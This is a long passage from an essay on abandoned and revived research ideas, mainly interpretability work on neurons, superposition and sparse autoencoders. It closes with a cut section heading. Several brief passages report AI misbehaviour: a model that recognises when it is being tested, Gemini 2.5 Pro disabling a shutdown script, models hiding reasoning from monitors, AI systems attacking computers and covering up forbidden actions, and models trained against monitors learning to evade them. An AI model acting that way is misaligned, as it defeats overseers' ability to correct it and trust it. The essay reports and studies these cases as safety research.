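Far more people know that neural networks came back than know that Google paid to re-examine cold fusion. Even cold fusion is unusually famous for a failure, since most correctly dropped ideas have no story at all.

Suppose a field has dropped 1,000 approaches, of which 20 would work under later conditions. Researchers revive half of those 20, and each success becomes a well-known story. Of the 980 that would never have worked, one in a hundred becomes a cautionary tale. A newcomer will then hear about ten successful revivals and about ten failures, and may conclude that half of all dropped approaches deserve another try, when only 2% do. If writers told half as many cautionary tales, the newcomer's estimate would rise to about two thirds, even though the approaches had not changed.

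Counting only the documented revivals leads to the opposite error, an underestimate of how many dropped approaches were workable. The field in this example would record ten successes out of 1,000, or 1%, because the other ten workable approaches are still counted as failures. Van Raan's figures for papers have the same limitation. He avoided the bias of studying only famous cases by starting from every sleeping paper, including the hundreds of thousands that never woke, but some of those may still have been right.

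To estimate a real success rate, somebody would have to list the approaches a field dropped in a given period, regardless of what became of them, then pick some at random and give each a fair trial with current tools. Nobody appears to have done this for any field. Google's project gave one idea a fair trial, but its backers chose that idea partly because success would have been so valuable.

A funder cannot learn much from how strongly researchers believe in their abandoned programme, though some of them may be right. Denicoff told Olazaran that he had lost count of the researchers who assured him they would have succeeded with one more year, or "just one more million dollars".

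## Interpretability: giving up on single neurons and returning to them

Some dropped ideas return while the people who dropped them are still working. In 2020 Nick Cammarata, then at OpenAI, helped convince interpretability researchers that neural networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In October 2026, by then at the AI company Goodfire, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his colleagues had misread their main examples. The essay started a public dispute about whether the field had spent years working around a problem that mostly did not exist.

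### Neurons, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A neuron in a modern network, like a unit in Rosenblatt's perceptron, adds up its weighted inputs. It then passes the sum through a simple function to produce a number called its activation, and researchers say the neuron fires when this number is large. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by computations of this kind. It would be much easier if each neuron stood for one recognisable thing. Early researchers did find neurons like that, but they also found *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to seemingly unrelated things.

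The leading explanation was *superposition*, the theory that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across several neurons. For example, two neurons can store three concepts if the first concept sets their activations to (1, 0), the second to (−½, √3/2) and the third to (−½, −√3/2). On a graph, these patterns are three arrows 120 degrees apart. To check for a concept, we multiply each neuron's activation by the matching number in that concept's pattern, add the two products, and treat a negative sum as "absent".

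If only the first concept is present, the three answers are 1, −½ and −½, which is exactly right. If the first two are present together, the answers are ½, ½ and −1, so the network still identifies the right concepts but at half strength. That error matters little when concepts rarely coincide. If each is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide in only about 0.03% of cases. But anyone who studied the first neuron alone would find that its activation changed with all three concepts, and might conclude that the neuron made no sense.

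The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. A network with two neurons might represent two concepts with the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons then respond to both concepts, even though the network has enough neurons to give each concept its own.

If superposition is the right explanation, researchers have to recover the patterns before they can study anything else. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Let *x* be the list of activations in one part of the model as it processes one word. The SAE turns *x* into a much longer list *f*, whose entries are called features, and then tries to rebuild *x* from it:

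*f* = max(0, *Wx* + *b*), and *x̂* = *Vf* + *c*.

Here *W*, *V*, *b* and *c* are numbers that the SAE learns. Training adjusts them over a very large number of examples to make

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

as small as possible. The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second grows with the total activity of the features, so it pushes most of them to zero. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate copy. The designers also fix the length of each column of *V*, since otherwise the SAE could shrink its features and enlarge *V* to compensate. After training, a person or another model looks at the texts that activate each feature and gives it a label.

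Nothing in the formula rewards features that people can understand or that the original model uses. Researchers hoped that sparsity would produce both properties, which is reasonable if superposition is true.

### How the verdict formed

The case against interpreting single neurons began with InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. Its most famous polysemantic neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret.

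In 2019 Cammarata and his colleague Chris Olah found what looked like superposition in a *circuit*, a group of connected neurons that together perform a task. One layer of InceptionV1 detected cars. In the next layer, the car signal seemed to spread across a set of neurons that detected dogs. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car signal among the dog neurons, and that later neurons could recover it from their combined activity. The circuit appeared in *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that introduced many researchers to this kind of work.

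The evidence from language models came in 2023 and covered far more neurons. In a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI, a language model read passages in which a neuron of the older model GPT-2 fired and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron detected. A model then predicted the neuron's activations from that explanation alone, and the project scored the explanation by how well the predictions matched the real activations. Cammarata says the project explained about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

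In the same year, researchers at Anthropic studied a small one-layer language model. A rater scored its neurons on a 14-point rubric, and the median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The team also trained an SAE on the model and found the SAE's features much easier to interpret than the neurons. To anyone choosing a method in 2023, SAEs seemed clearly better.

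*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes other reasons for giving up on single neurons. Explanations of a neuron could change with the dataset used to study it, concepts seemed to take a different form from one layer to the next, and recalling a single fact seemed to involve many neurons. By the time the paper was written, few interpretability tools used neurons at all.

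Some researchers kept studying single neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites work on the meaning of neurons from most years since 2021. In January 2026, nine months before Cammarata's essay, Arora and colleagues published their finding that neurons could match SAE features.

### Cammarata's reversal

Cammarata calls his essay an informal working hypothesis. He begins with the two old examples. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 (Leiphone), describes how he reached his new readings. In the 2010s, researchers studied a neuron by having a program generate the image that excited it most. InceptionV1's training images included so many dogs and cats that the generated images often drifted towards fur and whiskers, whatever the neuron was detecting. Cammarata's team made the generated images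 activate the network more like real photographs do. They also looked at what pushed each neuron's activation furthest below zero.

The cat-and-car neuron turned out to respond to V shapes. Pointed fox faces, jets of flame and the spray from a fireboat activated it, while round things such as balls and wheels pushed its activation in the opposite direction. This explanation is fairly persuasive because it also covers images that have nothing to do with cats or cars. The supposed dog neurons responded to objects that were symmetrical and directly facing the camera, as cars and dogs often are in photographs.

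Cammarata also reports that no later neuron uses the combination that he and Olah had taken for a hidden car. It was the only circuit of its kind that they published or that he ever saw, and he knows of no other published example.

He then asked why InceptionV1's last layers had looked so hard to interpret, and blamed ordinary faults in the architecture, made worse by weak tools. When he retrained the network with later architectural improvements but the same training data and size, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and found them all broadly legible. In the smaller ones a single neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for different kinds.

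This counts against superposition as Cammarata describes it, since a network that runs out of neurons should start combining unrelated things. A harsher test, which 雷峰网 also describes, counts against it too. He cut one early layer from 480 neurons to ten and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable, and one combined ten curve detectors that had each responded to a different angle.

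But the concepts in a language model may be harder to merge into sensible categories than curves at different angles are. The retrained networks also don't make the original one readable. Cammarata says the original architecture still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it. So the people who found those layers hard to read in 2020 were right. If Cammarata is correct, the mistake was to treat a badly designed network as typical and to explain the mess by superposition.

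Cammarata attributes most of the remaining cases to *recursive generalization*. As a network trains, a neuron that detects one thing starts to detect related things, and then things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. The idea first appeared in a subsection of *Multimodal Neurons*, a 2021 paper Cammarata co-wrote, and he describes that subsection as forgotten. At the time, he had not watched neurons develop during training.

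However, understanding how a neuron developed doesn't always make it useful. 雷峰网 describes a neuron that might first respond to yellow rapeseed flowers, then also to other yellow things and to dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli. Each step makes sense, but someone monitoring the model would still have to work out whether the neuron was firing for a dog or for broccoli.

Cammarata reports results from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. He counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation separately and calls them *poles*. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones, and about 7% have two related jobs. His team does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. He found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

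Cammarata acknowledges how much these shares depend on the analyst's choices. One choice is how much to count weak activations, since a neuron that fires strongly for the *Titanic* also fires weakly for other voyages and for steam engines. Another is whether to count closely related idioms in two languages as one thing. The audit tool also made neurons look worse than they were because it used only the preceding text. In several cases where the *Titanic* neuron seemed to be doing something unrelated, it was predicting the word "boat". In smaller samples, counting only strong activations, Cammarata estimates that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. He included a single overall number mainly because early reviewers felt lost without one.

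The jump from 1.7% to 90% is less dramatic than it looks. The OpenAI project tested whether a written explanation could predict a neuron's activations, while the audit tested whether each side of a neuron had one main job, which is probably an easier standard to meet. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five standards that researchers use for a unit with a single meaning, including a short description, a single causal role, and resistance to being split into smaller parts, and a unit can meet some of these but not others. The models and tools also differed. To find out how much the neurons themselves have improved, someone would have to apply the same test to GPT-2 and Qwen3-32B.

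### The November studies

On 10 November 2026, Goodfire published a technical companion to the essay, in which Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Each layer of such a model contains many small blocks of neurons, called experts, and a component called a router picks a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). They described three ways neurons could have turned out to be hopeless for interpretability, and tested each one.

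To test whether individual neurons have identifiable roles or only large groups of them do anything meaningful, the team set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero each time the model ran. The model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence therefore comes from the relatively few occasions when it fires strongly.

A neuron might also fire strongly for too many reasons to summarise. The team traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, then grouped similar cases into *modes*. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

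The last possibility was that descriptions of neurons would be too vague to predict anything. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it. A separate judge model used the description to tell passages where the neuron fired from random text, with 95% accuracy. In another test, the team switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

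The text-writing result is impressive because it's hard to achieve by accident. The 95% figure is easier to overrate. If a neuron fires in one passage out of a thousand, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't, the judge will raise about fifty false alarms for each correct detection. That could be good enough for research, but not for an alarm system that people have to respond to.

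The sparsity figures so far all come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models by finding how many neurons each had to keep per token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. In every family of ordinary models, the larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, this share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In the Granite family, the number rose only 1.4-fold.

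Goodfire's figure also depends on which neurons are counted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has one expert that is always on, in addition to those the router picks, and Goodfire left it untouched. The model keeps about 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts, but inneratom-ai included the always-on expert and found that it keeps about 18% of all its active neurons. By ranking all the active neurons together, inneratom-ai reduced this to 12% at the same loss. This correction is useful but does little to weaken the claim that neurons have interpretable roles. A model could need 286,000 neurons for a token even if each had a clear role, and a particular behaviour may depend on far fewer, as in Arora and colleagues' grammar task.

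Later in November, Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap published a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They examined what a neuron adds to the model's output when it fires, whereas earlier researchers had mostly examined what makes it fire. The study is a valuable check because Anthropic had done much to establish SAEs and has no obvious interest in Goodfire being right.

A neuron in a language model adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to the model's running state. Researchers interpreted these lists with the *J-lens*, an existing method from Anthropic researchers for reading out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. The automated description of when it fires doesn't mention the name John. But in both cases the neuron makes the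 model more likely to produce "John", so its output makes sense even though its inputs make it look polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so researchers could still see how the model recalled it.

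The 1% figure doesn't mean that only 1% of neurons respond to unrelated inputs. It also depends on the J-lens, which has known flaws. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that the method averages over many positions in a text, some of which add enough noise to corrupt the result. They offer an improved version.

| Source of the figure | Model | What the figure measures | Result |
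|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 | Neurons whose written explanation predicts their activations | About 1.7% |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Small one-layer model | Median neuron's score from a rater, out of 14 | 0 |
| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles with one main job | About 90% |
| Tigges and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Accuracy in telling text that fires a neuron from random text | 95% |
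| Shone and Dunlap | Open models, including Llama-3.1-8B | Sampled cases where a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once | About 1% or fewer |

Neurons matter for alignment mainly if they help people find or control bad behaviour. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tests this in open models. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in deliberately altered models. Unlike an SAE or a classifier, a neuron needs no further training or labels. The results suggest that neurons are a convenient and reasonably effective tool, though not clearly better than the alternatives.

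### What the critics dispute

One researcher called Cammarata's essay a major moment in scientific history, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. It also paraphrases three critics.

Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. He was not defending SAEs. In earlier notes, *Methodological disaster zone*, he granted that the intuition behind SAEs is "fairly clear and precise" while explaining a verse that mocks them, beginning with the complaint that training them is more art than science. His criticism of the essay was fair at the time, because Cammarata had published mainly examples and a preliminary audit. The two November studies partly answer it with tests whose results could have counted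 against neurons.

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which works on alignment theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. His figure and the 90% figure could both be roughly true, though they seem to contradict each other. In an informal note, Olah compares a neuron, or a feature, to a variable in a computer program. Somebody who knew what 90% of a program's variables stood for might still have little idea of what the program would do. Hilton's figure is harder to assess, because there is no agreed way to measure how much of a model people understand.

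Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that he also thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. The audit's flexible thresholds are good grounds for that objection. The size of the update also depends on prior beliefs, since someone who had followed the work of Arora and colleagues had less to revise than someone who still thought neurons were hopeless to interpret.

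Cammarata accepted some of this. He said that some readers had taken his claims too far, that he had not found a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. The last concession is important because superposition is a theory about combinations.

In the forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that outsiders cannot tell whether these techniques work on the leading companies' own models, whose architectures are secret. testingthewaters also recalls that a main purpose of interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. Descriptions of neurons come mostly from the text on which researchers happened to test them, so they may be least reliable in the unexpected situations where a safety team needs them.

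Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells interpretability products for language models and the life sciences, and customers will presumably pay more for methods that work on a model directly. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed an acquisition or partnership with Goodfire, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. None of this makes the results wrong, and Cammarata is criticising his own best-known research. But it is a reason to give more weight to the Anthropic fellows' study, and to tests by people with no commercial interest in the results.

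### What researchers remembered and what they forgot

The weakest part of the old verdict was its evidence from vision models. Researchers remembered that networks hide concepts among unrelated neurons, but probably few remembered that the published evidence for this came from one circuit in one network. Some of the same people had also published a paper containing the rival explanation, so the field had poorly remembered evidence that was reasonably well documented.

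The 2023 results were better evidence, because they covered many neurons and used explicit scores. But they only showed what the tools of the time could explain in two weak models. As people repeated the results, they came to treat them as a general fact about neurons, much as people had treated Palmer's negative result as a fact about stomachs. Researchers have since gained AI agents that can run many experiments on a single neuron, and methods for tracing a neuron's effects as well as its causes.

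Several of the original observations still hold. Some neurons are polysemantic by any reasonable standard, and facts involve many neurons at once. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that for AlexNet, an image network from 2012, principal components (the combinations of neurons along which a network's activity varies most) gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than neurons did.

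The theoretical argument for superposition also survives in a weaker form. The forum comment *We have strong evidence that interesting semantic features exist in superposition* argues that a well-trained network with many rarely used concepts would waste capacity if it used no superposition. Its author finds it more surprising that single neurons ever match single concepts. Cammarata's retrained networks are evidence that image models manage with broader categories instead, but a language model has to track far more separate facts and names, so broader categories may not be enough.

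Leaving neurons was not obviously a mistake. In 2023 an SAE gave interpretable features where neurons gave almost nothing, so it was sensible to try SAEs, and the negative results on them came later. The work on learned features also helped later research on neurons. Circuit tracing, which follows a computation through a model step by step, was developed largely with SAEs before Arora and colleagues adapted it to neurons. SAEs also gave them a baseline, without which nobody could have said whether neurons were good or bad.

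The field's mistake was not repeating the 2023 test with each new generation of tools. Repeating it would have taken little work, because the neurons are already there, whereas a new SAE needs a great deal of training for every model. A few researchers kept working on neurons, which is probably why the revival took three years instead of thirty. If nearly everyone now moves back to neurons because of a 90% estimate that depends on adjustable thresholds, the field could make the same mistake with SAEs. inneratom-ai is preparing a labelling study to test that estimate independently.

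## Interpretability: when leading teams announce a change of course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the tool that had largely replaced the analysis of single neurons. In March 2025, the team announced in *Negative results for sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., 2025) that it was cutting back on this work. The post is a far better record of failure than most because it includes the experiments, the team's reasons and its doubts. But people can easily shorten it to "DeepMind gave up on SAEs", when the team wrote that it was making them a lower priority.

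### What DeepMind tested

Nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to check an SAE's features against, so the team asked whether SAEs helped more than simpler methods on a practical task. The task was to detect harmful intent, meaning that a user is asking for something harmful, even if the request includes a *jailbreak* (text meant to get round a model's safety training).

The simpler method was a *linear probe*. It takes the list *x* of activations at one point in the model and calculates a score,

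*w* · *x* + *b*,

where the weights *w* and the number *b* come from training on labelled examples. A high score means "harmful". The team's SAE probes did the same with the SAE's features in place of *x*, but each used only a few features, from one to 50.

The team expected the SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe can use every activation, so it may pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples. A probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to do this.

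To test this on Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, the team trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources and with different jailbreaks. Some prompts looked harmful but only asked the model to do something innocent with a dangerous request, such as put it in capital letters.

Given one harmful and one harmless prompt from the unfamiliar set, the linear probe would score the harmful one higher about 99.9% of the time. The best single SAE feature did worse, although it came close in some cases after the team trained the SAEs further on chat data. Probes using five or more features closed most of the gap. They were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but lost more accuracy on unfamiliar ones than the linear probe did, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

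SAEs did help the team check the data. One of the features that best separated the harmful examples from the harmless ones responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting question marks. The team corrected this and similar flaws before comparing the methods, which helped the linear probe too. The team acknowledged that this made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs, though another group had found such flaws by simpler means.

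### What the team decided

The team wrote that it was "less excited" about research on understanding and improving SAEs and would explore other areas "at least for the short term". It said it was not committing to giving up on SAEs, and it still expected them to help investigate puzzling behaviour in models.

The probing result alone would not have changed the team's course. Other groups had reported poor results using SAEs to steer models or make them forget things, and SAEs had known defects, such as missing features. The team was most concerned by how hard it had been to find any task where SAEs clearly beat simpler methods. It concluded that the field had somewhat over-invested in SAEs.

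Smith and colleagues also said they might return to SAE research if they saw an especially important and tractable direction or significant progress on the core problems of SAEs. They admitted that it is extremely hard to tell fundamental problems from fixable ones. A funder could apply these conditions to a new SAE proposal by asking which of the known problems it solves.

### What the result counts against

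Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected in the comments that the experiment had not really tested SAEs. Even if an SAE split a model's activations perfectly into human concepts, he argued, a probe using a few of those concepts might handle unfamiliar prompts no better than a linear probe. He thought the team had instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts. That hypothesis is broader, and its failure would limit interpretability in general.

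This was a weak defence of interpretability, since Marks thought that when a method involving no understanding of the model beats SAEs, people should almost always lower their opinion of the whole field. He counts a linear probe used only as a classifier as such a method. *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* makes the same distinction, reserving the word "interpretability" for techniques that rely on human understanding of a model's internal computation.

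The DeepMind team partly agreed. In its post, the team wrote that it had become much less sure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. But one team member replied to Marks that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and that the size of the gap suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

One measurement supports this reply. The team trained probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, without limiting the probes to a few features. Compared with probes on the original activations, these scored only about 0.002 lower on familiar prompts but 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar ones. The SAE had evidently lost some information that mattered for the unfamiliar prompts, which is a defect in the SAE itself. So Marks seems to be right about the main comparison, but the experiment also produced some evidence against SAEs in particular.

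With Krieger's failed drugs, it was usually clearer which technology a bad result counted against.

### Later tests of SAEs

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used artificial data because the concepts in real data aren't known. They generated 3,200 random features in a space of only 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active in each example, and trained four kinds of SAE to recover them. In the more realistic version of the test, where some features were much more common than others, all four SAEs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, which would normally count as success, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features.

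The fourth kind, TopK, recovered 43%. In a simpler version, where every feature was equally common, it recovered 99.9% and the others recovered almost none. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because it sets a hard limit on how many features can be active at once, so training has less room to find a different way of rebuilding the data.

"SAEs find only 9% of true features" is therefore a poor way to remember this study. The figure also counts rare and common features equally, though the most common were active in about 6% of examples and the rarest in about three in a million. In the test's distribution, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. The SAEs recovered almost exclusively common features, so they captured more of the data than 9% suggests. This is of little help to a safety team if the concepts it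 needs are rare. The test also assumes superposition, so its results would matter less if Cammarata is right about neurons.

The team then turned to real language models and compared trained SAEs with versions in which it had fixed or restricted one part at random values.

| What the score measures | Trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the rebuilt activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
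| How well people or models can interpret the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making precise changes to the model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results badly weaken the case that good scores prove an SAE has found real features. But they don't show that SAEs are no better than chance, because the baselines learned a good deal. In one baseline, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to a random starting direction. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. A feature can meet that condition and still reach a similarity of 0.6 to a real concept at right angles to its starting direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in the smaller model's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

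*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested interpretability tools more broadly by having AI agents predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. Marks, one of the researchers, had said that DeepMind's result counted against interpretability tools in general, and this result does much the same.

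*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its method keeps the SAE's idea of rebuilding activations but replaces the features with sentences. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used these descriptions to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. In a separate test, agents with the tool were better than the alternatives at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. The tool may therefore help uncover something hidden even if similar tools add little for predicting a model's answers.

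### The pragmatic and ambitious positions

In December 2025 the DeepMind team went further and gave up complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) proposes that researchers start from a safety problem, choose a *proxy task* (a measurable version of the problem that they can study in today's models), and try the simplest methods first.

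Their main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's usual tests, but it was good at recognising when it was being tested. Researchers found a direction in its activations that represented this awareness and subtracted it. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. The researchers had not needed to understand the whole network to do this, and SAEs did no better than this simpler method.

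The DeepMind team also investigated one case without examining the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script so that it could finish a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

In hindsight, Nanda and colleagues thought they had spent much of 2024 on the wrong measure. They had tried to make SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features, without knowing how accurate a useful SAE had to be. They argued that more researchers should move towards practical work, given how people were currently spending their time. But they did not say that ambitious work was useless or should stop, and they could not rule out that it would succeed with more time and investment.

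Their advice could lead researchers to abandon a good idea after an unlucky start, because the team tries to find out within two weeks whether a new direction is promising and gives it up if nothing encouraging has appeared. The team replies that people can treat the two weeks as a check-in and decide to continue, and that many researchers err by persisting too long. This may be true, but undue persistence is also easier to see than premature abandonment. A review, *Balancing rigor and utility*, objects that the framework doesn't explain how a researcher would notice when a proxy task has stopped tracking the real goal.

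Leo Gao of OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity, answered within a week in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argued that fully understanding a model would make it much easier to distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour, for instance when judging whether the model is scheming. He compared this to using a debugger to see what is happening inside a program instead of guessing from a few printed messages. He also argued that full understanding would be more likely to carry over to future models than a method that works for unknown reasons, which may stop working without warning.

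As evidence of progress, Gao offered a method that trains small models with sparse circuits, in which few parts interact. In 2022, researchers had explained one simple behaviour of an ordinary language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500. Gao's team could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. To check a circuit, the researchers replaced everything outside it with average values and tested whether the model still performed the task.

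The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Gao's team built models to be easy to understand, while the earlier researchers studied an existing one. Gao acknowledges this, and also that neurons picked at random from the new models are much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. His next goal is a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018. The work is real progress towards understanding small networks, but it provides little evidence yet about the largest ones.

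One commenter on Gao's post doubted that the goal was possible, because a large model contains more detail than a person can hold in mind and a full answer to even one question would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the network. The commenter asked why the work should be called ambitious rather than pragmatic if researchers settle for answers that are merely more reliable. The commenter still wanted most of the ambitious agendas to continue and thought the two sides might not disagree much about what to do. Another commenter defended ambitious work on the grounds that training a model against a monitoring tool teaches it to evade the tool, and deeper understanding might be harder to evade.

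### Anthropic's change of priorities

Gao had named Anthropic's circuit tracing as another route to full understanding. A year later, on 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that its priorities had shifted too. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding networks, by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year it had moved towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new research that describes models' thinking at other levels of detail.

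Several of Lindsey's reasons concern current models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If people can learn less from what models write, they have a greater need for tools that inspect activations. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone has to find out why. The team also wants to anticipate how training will affect models' alignment.

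These are reasons to do other work first. They would apply even if the attempt to understand networks fully were going well, so they do not mean that the team judged it a failure. They do suggest that the team did not expect full understanding to solve these problems soon enough, or it would have had less reason to move. That expectation should matter much less to someone deciding whether to fund a ten-year project than to someone who needs results next year.

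How much an outsider should learn from a team's departure depends on how likely the team was to leave even if its approach was workable. Suppose a funder thinks an approach has a 50% chance of being workable, and that a team would leave an unworkable approach 80% of the time. If the team would also leave a workable approach 60% of the time to work on urgent problems, its departure should lower the funder's estimate only to about 43%. If the funder assumed 10% instead of 60%, the estimate would fall to about 11%. Further departures add little evidence if the same urgent problems caused them all.

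### What other researchers did next

Research on SAEs continued after DeepMind's announcement. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tried to improve them, while acknowledging that probes often match or beat them when labelled data is available. It described SAEs' clearest advantage as discovering unexpected features, which is close to what the DeepMind team had said. In June 2026, Der, Kamath and Thompson called SAEs "a valuable tool" in a project for Anthropic's fellowship programme. New papers followed in the summer and autumn, including *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026).

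Researchers also examined how to judge SAEs, for instance in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). But *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), published in October, still reports scores for detecting concepts and for making precise changes to a model, two of the measures on which Korznikov and colleagues had found that partly random SAEs did nearly as well as trained ones.

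Researchers have also kept trying to understand networks fully. Later posts linking to Gao's include a January 2026 collection of unexplained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters and a June 2026 report on a workshop about using statistical physics for ambitious interpretability. Goodfire moved in the opposite direction from DeepMind and Anthropic when Cammarata argued in October that the outlook for mechanistic interpretability may be far better than he had feared.

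This rules out a general abandonment of SAEs, but fewer people may be working on them than would have otherwise. Some of the papers may have been under way before the announcement, and researchers who quietly changed topic would not appear in them. Nobody appears to have compared grants, job advertisements or student projects from before and after the announcement. The DeepMind team did try to persuade others. A talk published by FAR.AI, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, presented the December posts to other researchers the day after they appeared.

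The effect of DeepMind's decision would be hard to isolate even with a careful comparison. Several groups published negative results on SAEs at about the same time, so a fall in SAE research after March 2025 could reflect the evidence as much as the team's reputation. Anthropic's shift is also hard to study because it began up to a year before the team announced it in December 2026. Anthropic's fellows, and anyone else who followed the team closely, could have responded long before the announcement.

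## Formal verification: what made proofs impractical, and what has changed

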